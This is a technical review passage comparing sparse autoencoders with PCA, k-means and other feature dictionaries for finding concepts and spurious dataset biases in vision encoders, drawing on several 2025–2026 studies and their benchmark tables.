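Images labelled with the concepts they contain allow a more direct test of what latents represent than accuracy after removal. Each method builds its features without seeing the labels, and researchers then check whether any feature matches each labelled concept. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs, PCA, matrix factorisation and k-means in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. The concepts were ordinary, such as people and furniture, so the result is evidence about the dictionaries in general and only indirectly about spurious features.

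### A test on labelled scenes

The encoder was DINOv3, which learns from images alone and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each patch of a photograph. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patches from ImageNet. They fitted k-means, PCA and SemiNMF to ImageNet patches too. (SemiNMF is a version of NMF that allows negative entries in the directions.)

The labels came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators outlined every object and surface. For each of 151 classes, the group fitted a linear probe to one feature at a time and kept the feature with the lowest loss. Average precision measures how well that feature ranks patches of the class above other patches, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Coverage is the share of classes whose best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of the 16 patches that most activate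 a feature that have the same label. Probe R is the fraction by which the best one-feature probe reduces the loss, compared with a prediction based only on how common the class is.

| Method | Active features per patch | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity | Probe R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.795 | 0.001 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.612 | 0.259 |
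| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.696 | 0.209 |
| SAE, plain ReLU | 379 | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.748 | 0.441 |
| SAE, Matryoshka | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.405 | 0.808 | 0.402 |
| SAE, Matryoshka with TopK | 64 | 0.389 | 0.576 | 0.788 | 0.479 |

(An appendix gives the Matryoshka SAE's coverage as 0.450.)

The best SAE covers 87 of the 151 classes, the plain SAE about 40, PCA and SemiNMF 12 each, and k-means four. These differences are large and in the direction that the theory of superposition predicts. On purity, k-means scores higher than the plain SAE in Beattie and colleagues' own figures, although they write that SAEs lead on that measure too.

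### How fair the comparison is

K-means scores poorly on average precision partly because it used so many clusters. If a class makes up 1% of all patches and the 16,384 clusters are equally large, the class would fill about 164 clusters. Even a cluster that contains nothing else would hold only 0.6% of the class, so its average precision would be below 0.02. High purity with almost no coverage is what one would expect if k-means had split the concepts into small, clean pieces. The group reports no run with fewer clusters, so the k-means result is weak evidence of how well clustering works with a sensible number of clusters.

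PCA had the opposite problem, because its row in the table uses only 256 components. The plain SAE therefore had 64 times as many chances to match each class. The group also tried 1,024 components, the most PCA can provide here. In exact PCA, those include the first 256, so the reported row may slightly understate how well PCA can match the classes.

A random dictionary of the same width would show how much of the SAE's lead comes from having more features, but Beattie and colleagues did not test one. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on an earlier encoder, DINOv2, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They looked for features active on nearly all the ImageNet classes in some broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no others. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE latents from all of the encoder's layers,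 and six among the same number of random vectors. So width alone probably doesn't explain the lead over PCA, though only about one latent in a thousand passed this test, and Olson and colleagues ran neither PCA nor clustering.

The number of active features is less of a concern. The plain SAE used more of them per patch than PCA, but the two Matryoshka versions used far fewer and did better still.

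The comparison used labels only to select settings. Probe loss on ADE20K's training images determined the encoder layer for every method and, for the SAEs, the combination of sparsity penalty and learning rate from a grid of 24. An auditor looking for an unknown artefact would lack the labels to do this. The choice of SAE and layer matters a good deal. Coverage more than doubles between the plain SAE and the best one, and in a test of the Matryoshka design, average precision rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24.

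One-feature probes also test each axis separately, not the space the axes span. PCA's components could together contain all the information about beds and still fail because each component mixes beds with something else. Beattie and colleagues argue that the task requires this kind of test, because nobody can browse features that make no sense individually. That is reasonable, but it makes PCA with Varimax rotation the obvious missing baseline.

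The choice of encoder mattered even more than the choice of method. When Beattie and colleagues switched their best SAE design from DINOv3 to Perception Encoder, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, coverage fell from 0.576 to 0.092 and mean average precision from 0.389 to 0.110, hardly better than PCA on DINOv3. They suggest that training on images alone produces embeddings that are easier to decompose. Most work on spurious features uses CLIP, so the SAE's large lead on DINOv3 may not carry over. They report no PCA result for Perception Encoder, so PCA may have fallen just as far.

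### Reading a list of 16,384 latents

Labels were used to find the best latent for each class, whereas an auditor has to find it by inspecting latents. PCA covered one class for every 21 components, the plain SAE one for every 410 latents, and the best SAE one for every 188. An auditor who can inspect 250 features picked at random would therefore do better with PCA. SAEs do better only if the auditor can inspect thousands of latents or has some way to rank them.

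Beattie and colleagues tested a ranking on *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. They trained SAEs on 24,800 images and scored each latent by how well its strongest activation in an image separates two subspecies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \lvert\, 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 \,\rvert$$

Ranking the latents requires labels for the subspecies but not for wing traits, so an auditor who has only class labels is in the same position. An expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs of subspecies. The number that matched a trait biologists already use to tell the pair apart was three for the first pair, five for the second and four for the third. The top latent matched such a trait in all three pairs. The ranking also revealed a mislabelled specimen.

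This result is encouraging for auditing because the same ranking would also surface a spurious feature. If a museum had photographed one subspecies on blue card and the other on white, the card color would have ranked as high as any wing marking. But within each pair, all the latents that the expert confirmed showed the same trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing, so the five inspections revealed only one known difference. The lists pooled several SAEs, which makes duplicates more likely. PCA components could be ranked the same way, but the group did not try that either.

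### Matches that survive an edit

A latent can match a label without representing the labelled thing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested for this by editing images. They trained four SAE designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels were 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape, from the CUB dataset and 80 kinds of objects from COCO's everyday scenes.

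They first treat each latent as either active or inactive and compare it with each label using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Because an SAE may split a concept across several latents, they also let up to three latents stand for one label and count the label as present if any of them is active. These groups matched the labels better than single latents did, but every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings.

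Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, and Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs scored higher as they grew. They therefore subtracted the untrained score, and trained SAEs still scored clearly higher. The ADE20K comparison lacks this correction.

For the second step, the group had an image generator change one thing in a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one or deleting an umbrella. After checks, this left 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score is

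$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the latents matched to the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. Random activations and untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird embeddings, matches kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On scenes, three of the four designs responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderately sized dictionaries. Beattie and colleagues used 16,384 latents throughout and made no edits, so some of their matched latents may respond poorly to edits.

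In one failure, the latent that best matched "sports ball" in a TopK SAE had four tennis pictures as its top images, one of which contained no visible ball. This latent is a mistake judged by the labels, but an auditor would see it as combining an object with its usual surroundings, as with the water bird on water. The auditor could tell from the top images that the encoder represents tennis, but not whether a classifier using this latent relies on the ball, the racket or the court.

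The edits also affected latents that should not have reacted. On average, latents matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds, which Klotz and colleagues consider low. Some of this switching probably came from the image generator rather than the SAEs, because the generator sometimes changed more than it should have. In a blind check, the group rejected 11% of the bird pairs that its automatic filter had accepted.

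Klotz and colleagues did not test PCA or clustering, though K-means would have been easy to add because its clusters are already either active or inactive. Their results also differ from those of Beattie and colleagues on how much the encoder matters. On COCO, matches were about as good with CLIP as with DINOv2. The difference could come from the embeddings, which describe whole images in one study and patches in the other, or from Perception Encoder itself.

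### Whether anyone can name the latents

Labels can only confirm concepts that annotators thought of. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a description of a latent predicts when it will be active. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and one model captions each square. A language model is given the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the latent, and generates a description of what the latent might represent. It then uses this description to predict the activations on ten more images, five of them random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

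The group scored three SAE designs on three encoders and three datasets, for a total of 27 combinations. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time. Earlier work used the monosemanticity score in the last column to show that SAE latents in CLIP are more uniform than CLIP's neurons.

| Design | Share of latents active | Variance explained | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
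| Plain ReLU | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All 27 SAEs reconstruct the embeddings well, but many of their latents are hard to describe. Chiaburu and colleagues also report that the two interpretability scores, monosemanticity and autointerpretability, don't correlate across the 27. A pooled correlation can mislead because monosemanticity depends heavily on the encoder, but the scores still disagree when the encoder and dataset are the same. In all nine such comparisons, the plain SAE has the highest monosemanticity and MP-SAE has the lowest. TopK has the lowest autointerpretability in all nine, and MP-SAE has the highest in six.

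The low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because the plain SAE here had half its latents active, which is not sparse in any useful sense. The plain SAE of Beattie and colleagues had about 2% active. The TopK SAEs here also contained pairs of latents with nearly identical directions, which probably explains why TopK does so badly in this study and so well on ADE20K.

In a small survey, 16 participants looked at the top images for two latents, and most correctly identified "branches" and "water", the kind of background features an auditor would want to recognise. The participants' predictions of where the latents would be active correlated with the true activations at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the language model and the participants tended to do well on the same ones (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence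 interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two latents are too few to estimate how often people would succeed, and the study didn't include PCA components or clusters for comparison.

### Satellite embeddings, where PCA covers more concepts

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared SAEs with the broadest set of baselines, and PCA scored higher on coverage than SAEs. The paper used two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which describe each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface with 64 and 128 numbers respectively. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, of which about 16 were active per square. Besides PCA and NMF, the baselines included independent component analysis (ICA), which is closely related to Varimax and finds directions whose amounts are as independent of one another as possible.

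The concepts came from 14 published maps of things like crops, roads and soil types. A feature covers a class if its AUROC for that class reaches a threshold, in either direction. The table gives the number of classes covered, out of 159 for AlphaEarth.

| Features | AlphaEarth, 0.60 | AlphaEarth, 0.65 | Tessera, 0.60 | Tessera, 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw dimensions | 151 | 147 | 133 | 127 |
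| PCA | 153 | 143 | 132 | 123 |
| ICA | 149 | 128 | 115 | 94 |
| NMF | 139 | 114 | 131 | 122 |
| SAE, ReLU | 111 | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 140 | 116 | 111 | 80 |
| SAE, Matryoshka | 146 | 126 | 117 | 98 |
| SAE with fixed random directions | 129 | 110 | – | – |

No SAE matches PCA in any column, although the SAEs had 8 to 16 times as many candidate features. This seems to contradict the ADE20K result, where SAEs covered three to seven times as many classes as PCA.

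Much of the conflict may come from the measures. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the data. Scores on a PCA component are normally distributed and average one standard deviation higher for the class than for everything else. An SAE latent is active on 40% of the class and 0.2% of the rest.

| | AUROC | Average precision | Members of the class among 16 top images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA component | 0.76 | 0.04 | About 2 |
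| SAE latent | 0.70 | 0.27 | About 11 |

(The last column assumes a collection of 10,000 images and that, among images that activate the latent, activation strength is unrelated to class membership.) The component scores higher on AUROC because it carries a little information about every member of the class, while the latent scores higher on average precision because most of the images that activate it belong to the class. Benson and colleagues used AUROC on samples with equal numbers of members and non-members, and Beattie and colleagues used average precision at the natural frequencies, so both results could hold for the same embeddings. Average precision is more relevant to an auditor who looks at top images.

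Benson and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. They sorted the classes into 20 broad groups, such as water and cropland, and counted how many groups each feature detected with an AUROC of at least 0.65. The median was 12 groups for a raw AlphaEarth dimension and nine for a principal component, while 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's latents detected at most one. When they picked the most specific feature for each group, the SAE latents were more specific than the raw dimensions but detected the groups less accurately, with a mean AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.84 for the raw dimensions.

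That 88% includes only 8% of latents that matched exactly one group, and the other 80% matched none. A feature that is either on or off has an AUROC of $0.5 + (t - f)/2$, where $t$ is the share of the class on which it is active and $f$ the share of everything else. To reach 0.65, it must be active on at least 30% of the class, which is rare for a latent that is active on 1.6% of the Earth's surface. An SAE with fixed random directions was just as specific, at 89%, so this specificity comes from sparsity and not from what the dictionary learned.

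The monosemanticity score has the same weakness. On AlphaEarth, a feature that is equally active everywhere would score 0.262, and PCA and ICA components averaged the same. The trained SAEs averaged 0.46 to 0.47, but the SAE with random directions averaged 0.44. Klotz and colleagues likewise found that the average score hardly changed when they replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one. Sparsity alone may therefore explain much of the high scores of SAE latents in CLIP.

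Learning the dictionary did improve reconstruction. With 16 active features, the BatchTopK SAE explained 97% of AlphaEarth's variance, compared with 78% for random directions and 70% for the first 16 principal components. But PCA can also use different components for different inputs. When Benson and colleagues kept the 16 largest of all 64 components for each square, PCA explained 88%, which closes two thirds of the gap between PCA and the SAE with no training beyond PCA.

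They also tried using the latents for discovery. Three hand-picked latents seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and northern types, and this division matched maps of climate and natural vegetation. They then used several such latents to divide all the forest images, but the result agreed with the maps only about as well as 50 random divisions into compact regions did. Neighbouring places have similar climates, so almost any regional split would look meaningful, and the match between the three latents and the maps is weak evidence of a discovery.

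### From common objects to rare artefacts

Beds and people differ from rulers and bandages in ways that affect both SAEs and PCA, the first of which is frequency. Beattie and colleagues trained an SAE on 56,300 pictures of fish and tested it on ten body parts. The SAE covered seven, and average precision was clearly lower for parts that filled fewer patches. In Klotz and colleagues' bird data, purple underparts were so rare that none of the top four images for the matched latents showed them, though that SAE had only 256 latents.

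Artefacts in photographs can easily be rarer than this. If 1% of skin images contain a ruler and the ruler covers 5% of each, it appears in one patch in 2,000. An object that fills 1% of all patches is 20 times as common, so if both are equally strong, a latent for the object lowers the training loss 20 times as much. Even among the everyday objects of ADE20K, 64 of 151 classes had no latent in the best SAE that met a fairly lenient standard.

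Training the SAE on the audited images would make the artefact more common in its training data, but such collections are often small. On the bird dataset, Klotz and colleagues found that the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed test images less well as their dictionaries grew, which they attribute to overfitting. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a large dictionary trained on general photographs, where the artefact is rare, and a small one trained on the audited images.

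Some artefacts, such as a colour cast or traces of JPEG compression, affect every patch of an image and so have no outline. A test based on outlined objects doesn't measure whether an SAE or PCA would isolate them.

Many of the objects in ADE20K also appear alongside a variety of other objects, whereas a spurious feature mostly appears with one class. The tennis latent suggests that SAEs do merge features that usually appear together. The editing test could measure this directly, but none of these studies used it to paste a ruler into photographs of malignant lesions, remove it from photographs of benign ones, and check which latents or components respond.

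The ADE20K result makes it more likely that an SAE has a recognisable feature for an artefact that is common and distinct enough to resemble an ordinary object. For rarer artefacts, SAEs could have a larger lead over PCA, because PCA runs out of directions, or no lead, because neither method represents them. A breakdown of the PCA and SAE scores by how common each class is would help decide between these possibilities, but Beattie and colleagues give one only for the SAE on fish.

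## Do sparse features find known dataset biases better?

Researchers already know the spurious features in Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, so they can check whether a method finds them. ConceptScope, which uses a sparse autoencoder, does better on this test than the methods that cluster a classifier's failures. But it also differs from those methods in several ways unrelated to sparsity, and nobody has tested PCA or k-means with the same procedure.

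### How ConceptScope picks out a bias

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on ImageNet, using patch embeddings from the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. A latent's strength in an image is its average activation over the patches. They discarded latents that never reached a strength of 0.5 in any ImageNet image, because these tended to be unclear, and latents that were active too often to mean much. This left 3,103 latents. They used GPT-4o to name these for about $7, but the names are only for human readers and aren't used in the later steps.

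The lower limit is harder to reach for small artefacts. A ruler that covers 5% of an image would need an average activation of 10 on its own patches to give the image a strength of 0.5.

The next step needs class labels, but no labels for spurious features. For each class $y$, ConceptScope takes the 20 strongest latents and 128 training images. It masks the region $m_c$ where latent $c$ is active, and measures how close the result is to the class name in CLIP's embedding space. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the class name, then

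$$N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \odot (1 - m_c))}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x \odot m_c)}{P(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad A = \frac{N + S}{2}$$

$N$ measures necessity, or how much similarity the image loses without the region. $S$ measures sufficiency, or how much similarity the region keeps on its own. In one picture of a freight car, hiding the region for "freight train" lowered the similarity to "freight car" from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only that region raised it to 0.27. That gives $N = 1.25$, $S = 1.08$ and $A \approx 1.17$. Hiding the graffiti or the rails barely changed the similarity, and showing either one alone lowered it.

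Latents with a high $A$ for the class are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context" concepts. A context concept counts as a "bias" if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

CLIP's own biases could distort these scores. Choi and Lim checked this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave the ocean versions a higher similarity to "albatross" (0.281 against 0.252), but on both backgrounds the seabird latent still had a much higher $A$ than the ocean latent. The score depends on changes within an image, which seems to cancel much of the bias, at least for this class.

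Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. Masking works only for features that have a location. If a colour cast affects every patch, showing only its region leaves the image unchanged, so $S = 1$, and hiding its region removes the whole image, so $N$ is high. ConceptScope would probably classify the cast as part of the class.

The threshold for bias also compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class. If half the water birds and half the land birds stood on grass, grass could count as a bias for both, although it wouldn't help predict the label. A few context concepts are usually much stronger than the rest, so nearly every class will have some "bias" whether or not its images are unusual.

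### Precision among the top ten images

The NICO++ test uses the same six classes and six settings as FACTS. In the training images, each class appears mostly in one setting, such as mammals with rocks and birds with grass. The 1,800 test images remove this correlation by including 50 images of each class in each setting. To score ConceptScope, Choi and Lim take, for example, a latent that it flagged as a bias for mammals, list the ten bird images where that latent is strongest, and find the share labeled "rocks". Precision at 10 is the average share over all such pairings. Random lists would score 17%.

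Domino and FACTS cluster a classifier's failures. ViG-Bias extends FACTS by first masking everything in each image except the regions that most influenced the classifier. GH-ESD (2025) also starts from failures but uses language instead of clusters. A language model proposes descriptions of what goes wrong, and a vision-language model scores how well each image fits each description. The method keeps the descriptions for which errors are more common among images that fit better.

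| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% link | NICO++, 90% | NICO++, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74.0% |

(The GH-ESD row comes from its own paper and the rest from Choi and Lim, who copied the rivals' scores from the ViG-Bias paper.)

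Waterbirds and CelebA no longer separate the leading methods. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each kind are on water, so a random list of ten images will have about five on water. Any method that roughly detects the background will score close to 100%. For example, a direction might have normally distributed scores that average 1.5 standard deviations higher for images on water. Its AUROC would be only 0.86, but in a set of 1,300 images, half of them on water, about 9.9 of its top ten would show water.

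Waterbirds may also be too easy for some newer encoders. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test of spurious correlations because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer didn't seem to pick them up.

That leaves NICO++, where ConceptScope leads ViG-Bias by 6 to 13 percentage points, or about one image in each list of ten. This lead is unlikely to be noise, because the standard deviation over four separately trained SAEs was below two points, and the scores in different papers for Domino and FACTS on NICO++ agree to within about three points. (On the other two datasets they differ by as much as ten.) But the lead comes from a single dataset, and some of its six settings overlap. For example, "outdoor" must also describe many of the pictures labelled as grass, rocks or water.

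### What the lead can and can't be due to

ConceptScope's lead may come from its sparse features, but it may also come from not depending on a classifier's mistakes. ConceptScope finds the biases in the training images, where the link between class and setting is strong, and then ranks test images by a latent's activation. FACTS and ViG-Bias have to infer the setting from the errors of a model trained for the purpose. This would explain why their scores mostly rise with the strength of the link, while ConceptScope's barely change.

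ConceptScope also works with image patches, whereas Domino and FACTS use a single embedding for the whole image, in which the animal may outweigh the rocks. ViG-Bias gained four to six points over FACTS just by masking images, without an SAE, so better use of location probably explains part of ConceptScope's lead too.

PCA and k-means would fit into the same procedure. With k-means on patch embeddings, the patches in a cluster would form the mask, and the share of an image's patches in that cluster would be the concept's strength in the image. With PCA, each end of a component could serve as a concept. Choi and Lim report no such test in their main results or appendix. The closest thing in the appendix is a discussion of HU-MCD, which cuts images into segments and clusters them. They argue that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", while the SAE separates military aircraft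 from commercial ones, but they give no scores.

They also didn't try the simplest alternative for this dataset, which is to rank the bird images by similarity to the phrase "rocks". Someone would have to name the setting, but the test would show how much of the 74% comes from discovering the right concept and how much from ranking images well once the concept is known.

### Captions as the alternative

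In a separate test, Choi and Lim compared SAE latents with captions. Two vision-language models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, described each image, and a language model then judged whether the description implied a given attribute. For the SAE, they chose the latent that best matched the attribute. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attributes | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | SAE latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
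| Backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Hair, accessories and other traits (CelebA) | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The setup favours the SAE, because its latent and threshold were chosen using labelled training images, while the captions used no labels. The captioning models were also only asked to describe the image in detail. They often left out the background, though they weren't often wrong when they mentioned it. For one image of a bird in front of bamboo, BLIP-2 mentioned a young girl holding a bird but not the plants. On Waterbirds, its precision was 0.79, close to the SAE's 0.81, but its recall was only 0.25, compared with 0.77 for the SAE. Asking the model directly about the background might have closed much of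 the gap.

Low recall, like unreliable latents, matters less for discovery. Suppose captions mention water for only a quarter of the images that show it. If 95% of water birds and 5% of land birds are on water, the word will appear in about 24% of captions for water birds and 1% of those for land birds. That difference would be easy to see when comparing the two lists of words.

*SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework that looks for unexpected associations in captions, offers some support. Without bird or background labels, it extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent words for the Waterbirds test images. This shows that captions name the backgrounds, but it is weaker evidence that the framework can find the spurious correlation, because backgrounds in the usual test set are balanced to remove that correlation.

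### Biases in ImageNet without an answer key

ConceptScope flagged an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across several real-world datasets. For instance, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches, and only 15% are underwater. ConceptScope also linked bridegrooms to an East Asian setting, necklaces to mannequins, some dog breeds to dog shows, and reptiles to terrariums. In SUN397, a scene dataset, it linked ice rinks to New York City.

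An auditor could learn something from a list like this, and producing it took no labels beyond the classes. But Choi and Lim show selected examples and don't report how many of the flagged concepts a person would agree with. The list also describes only the dataset. If a beach appears in 75% of the pictures, a classifier may or may not use it as a shortcut.

To see how the concepts relate to classifier accuracy, Choi and Lim split the test images of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual. They measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the bias was weak, lower again when only the target was weak, and lowest when both were weak. The same order appeared on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. This is consistent with the classifiers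 using the bias concepts. However, a turtle that isn't on a beach may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, which could lower accuracy too, and Choi and Lim didn't repeat the split with context concepts that ConceptScope had not flagged.

Graffiti on freight cars has the best outside support of their ImageNet examples, because Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that classifiers rely on it. They found it by running PCA on a classifier's features, one class at a time, and having people inspect the components. SAEs therefore succeeded in rediscovering a known bias, but it isn't one that PCA misses.

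### Reading shortcuts from a model's circuits

The same graffiti reappears in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, by Chen, Li and Peng, which replaces the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the embedding at one layer. A transcoder instead imitates the computation between layers. It turns the input $x^l$ of each layer's feed-forward network into sparse latents, and uses the latents from that layer and all earlier ones to predict the network's output:

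$$z^l = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Here $\phi$ sets small values to zero. The influence of latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ is the dot product of what $s$ writes and what $t$ reads. This can be large for two latents that are never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the frequency with which both are active:

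$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0,\ a_t > 0)\ \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

These weights predict which latents affect CLIP's accuracy. On 50 ImageNet classes, replacing the ten most influential latents with their averages cut accuracy from 60% to 22%. Without the frequency factor, the same procedure cut it only to 48%, and replacing random latents did not lower it.

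To find spurious features, Chen and colleagues look for concepts that have a high weight towards a class but rarely appear with it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which match the findings from 2023. They don't count false alarms. The frequency factor also lowers the weight of latents that are seldom active together, because those weights are often misleading, yet the search looks for exactly such pairs.

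Chen and colleagues' rule is nearly the opposite of ConceptScope's, which flags context that is common in a class, such as the beach behind the turtles. Chen and colleagues would call a beach "causal" if the model relied on it and it appeared in most turtle pictures. They draw images from three datasets to make this less likely, but beaches could be common in the turtle pictures of all three. An auditor would want to catch both kinds of feature, but neither rule catches both.

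Their removal test changes little besides the dictionary. They trained a linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 to classify Waterbirds, then found one set of latents involved in classifying training images with water backgrounds and another for land backgrounds. They replaced the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets. They did the same with two kinds of SAE of equal size and sparsity.

| Dictionary | Land birds on land | Water birds on land |
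| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 98% | 48% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Transcoder, random latents | 100% | 22% |

The transcoder and SpLiCE, whose dictionary consists of word embeddings, both clearly beat the SAEs here. However, a person chose which words SpLiCE removed, and it worked only on the last layer. The comparison did not include PCA or k-means. The method also needed the background of each training image, so the experiment tested removing a bias rather than discovering one.

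The table leaves out land birds on water, the group most likely to lose accuracy if a correction simply makes the probe predict "water bird" more often. This kind of shift seems possible, because replacing random latents pushed the probe strongly towards "land bird", raising one column to 100% and lowering the other to 22%.

### Tests that change only the dictionary

A fair test of sparse features would keep the encoder, the ranking and the images fixed, and swap the SAE for PCA or k-means. Beattie and colleagues came close to this for ordinary objects, but no published study does it for spurious features. An older comparison, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), found that k-means directions scored higher on an interpretability index than those of a small, early SAE, but an interpretable direction may not match any bias.

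The closest evidence comes from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). Its method moves an image's embedding along one dictionary direction, to the limit of the values seen in real images, and a diffusion model generates a new image from the result. If the new image changes a classifier's answer but a "teacher" (a person or an unbiased model) judges that the true class is the same, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label. The paper measures improvement by Gain, the share of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% that retraining closes.

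Different dictionaries were tested on Square, an artificial dataset where the label is the brightness of a small square and the background brightness matches it in 98% of training images. Directions fitted to labels for the four underlying factors gave a Gain of 79.2%. Directions from SVD, which here amounts to PCA, gave 78.2% without labels. Each figure is from a single run, and the labelled version had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over four runs, so the two are about equal.

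This result is encouraging for PCA, but the problem was easy. Bender and colleagues had trained the encoder to predict exactly those four factors, so a few directions were enough. SVD found both kinds of brightness but mixed up horizontal and vertical position. The ruler and the ink mark were mixed up in the same way, but here the failure did not matter because position was not the shortcut.

Tests of SAEs on other data ranked latents by their effect on a classifier. A sparse regression first selected the latents that best predicted the classifier's output. The method then edited images along each one, and counted an edit only if the real classifier changed its answer and the latent moved in the intended direction when the encoder processed the edited image. In one task, a latent with the unhelpful name "hertfordshire" seemed to change 309 answers according to the embeddings alone, but only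 four of those changes passed both checks.

Two of these tests had planted shortcuts. In the first, each image showed about four three-digit numbers out of a possible 1,000. The label was whether 128 appeared, and 713 was planted alongside it as the shortcut. The latents for 128 and 713 ranked in the top two, and no other latent changed any answers. Retraining raised average group accuracy from 74% to 87%.

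SAEs should do best in this situation, with 1,000 rare features in a 512-dimensional embedding. But the conditions were also ideal. Bender and colleagues had trained the encoder to recognise the numbers, and they gave the SAE 1,000 latents with four active at a time, matching the true number of features and the average per image.

The second test used the task of telling fireboats from lifeboats in ImageNet. Bender and colleagues kept only training images in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats did not. The latent for water jets ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. However, they had used that same latent to decide which images had a water jet, so the SAE was certain to have a direction for the shortcut. They describe the result as a check on the ranking and not a discovery.

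They also tried freight cars against passenger cars without planting a spurious feature. Using a public SAE with 6,144 latents, the method ranked rail tracks second and graffiti third, behind a latent for the body of the car. They call the tracks a new finding, although ConceptScope had already listed tracks as common context for freight cars. The edited images do add evidence that a classifier relies on the tracks. The practical effect was small, since the classifier misclassified only two of 45 test images with tracks.

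The ranking would also work with principal components. But Bender and colleagues used SVD only on Square, where four directions suffice, and SAEs only on the other datasets, so they never compared the two on the same images. Running SVD on the numbers would have been especially informative, because 1,000 numbers can't each have their own direction when only 512 orthogonal directions are available.

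## What tests on language models say about sparse autoencoders in audits

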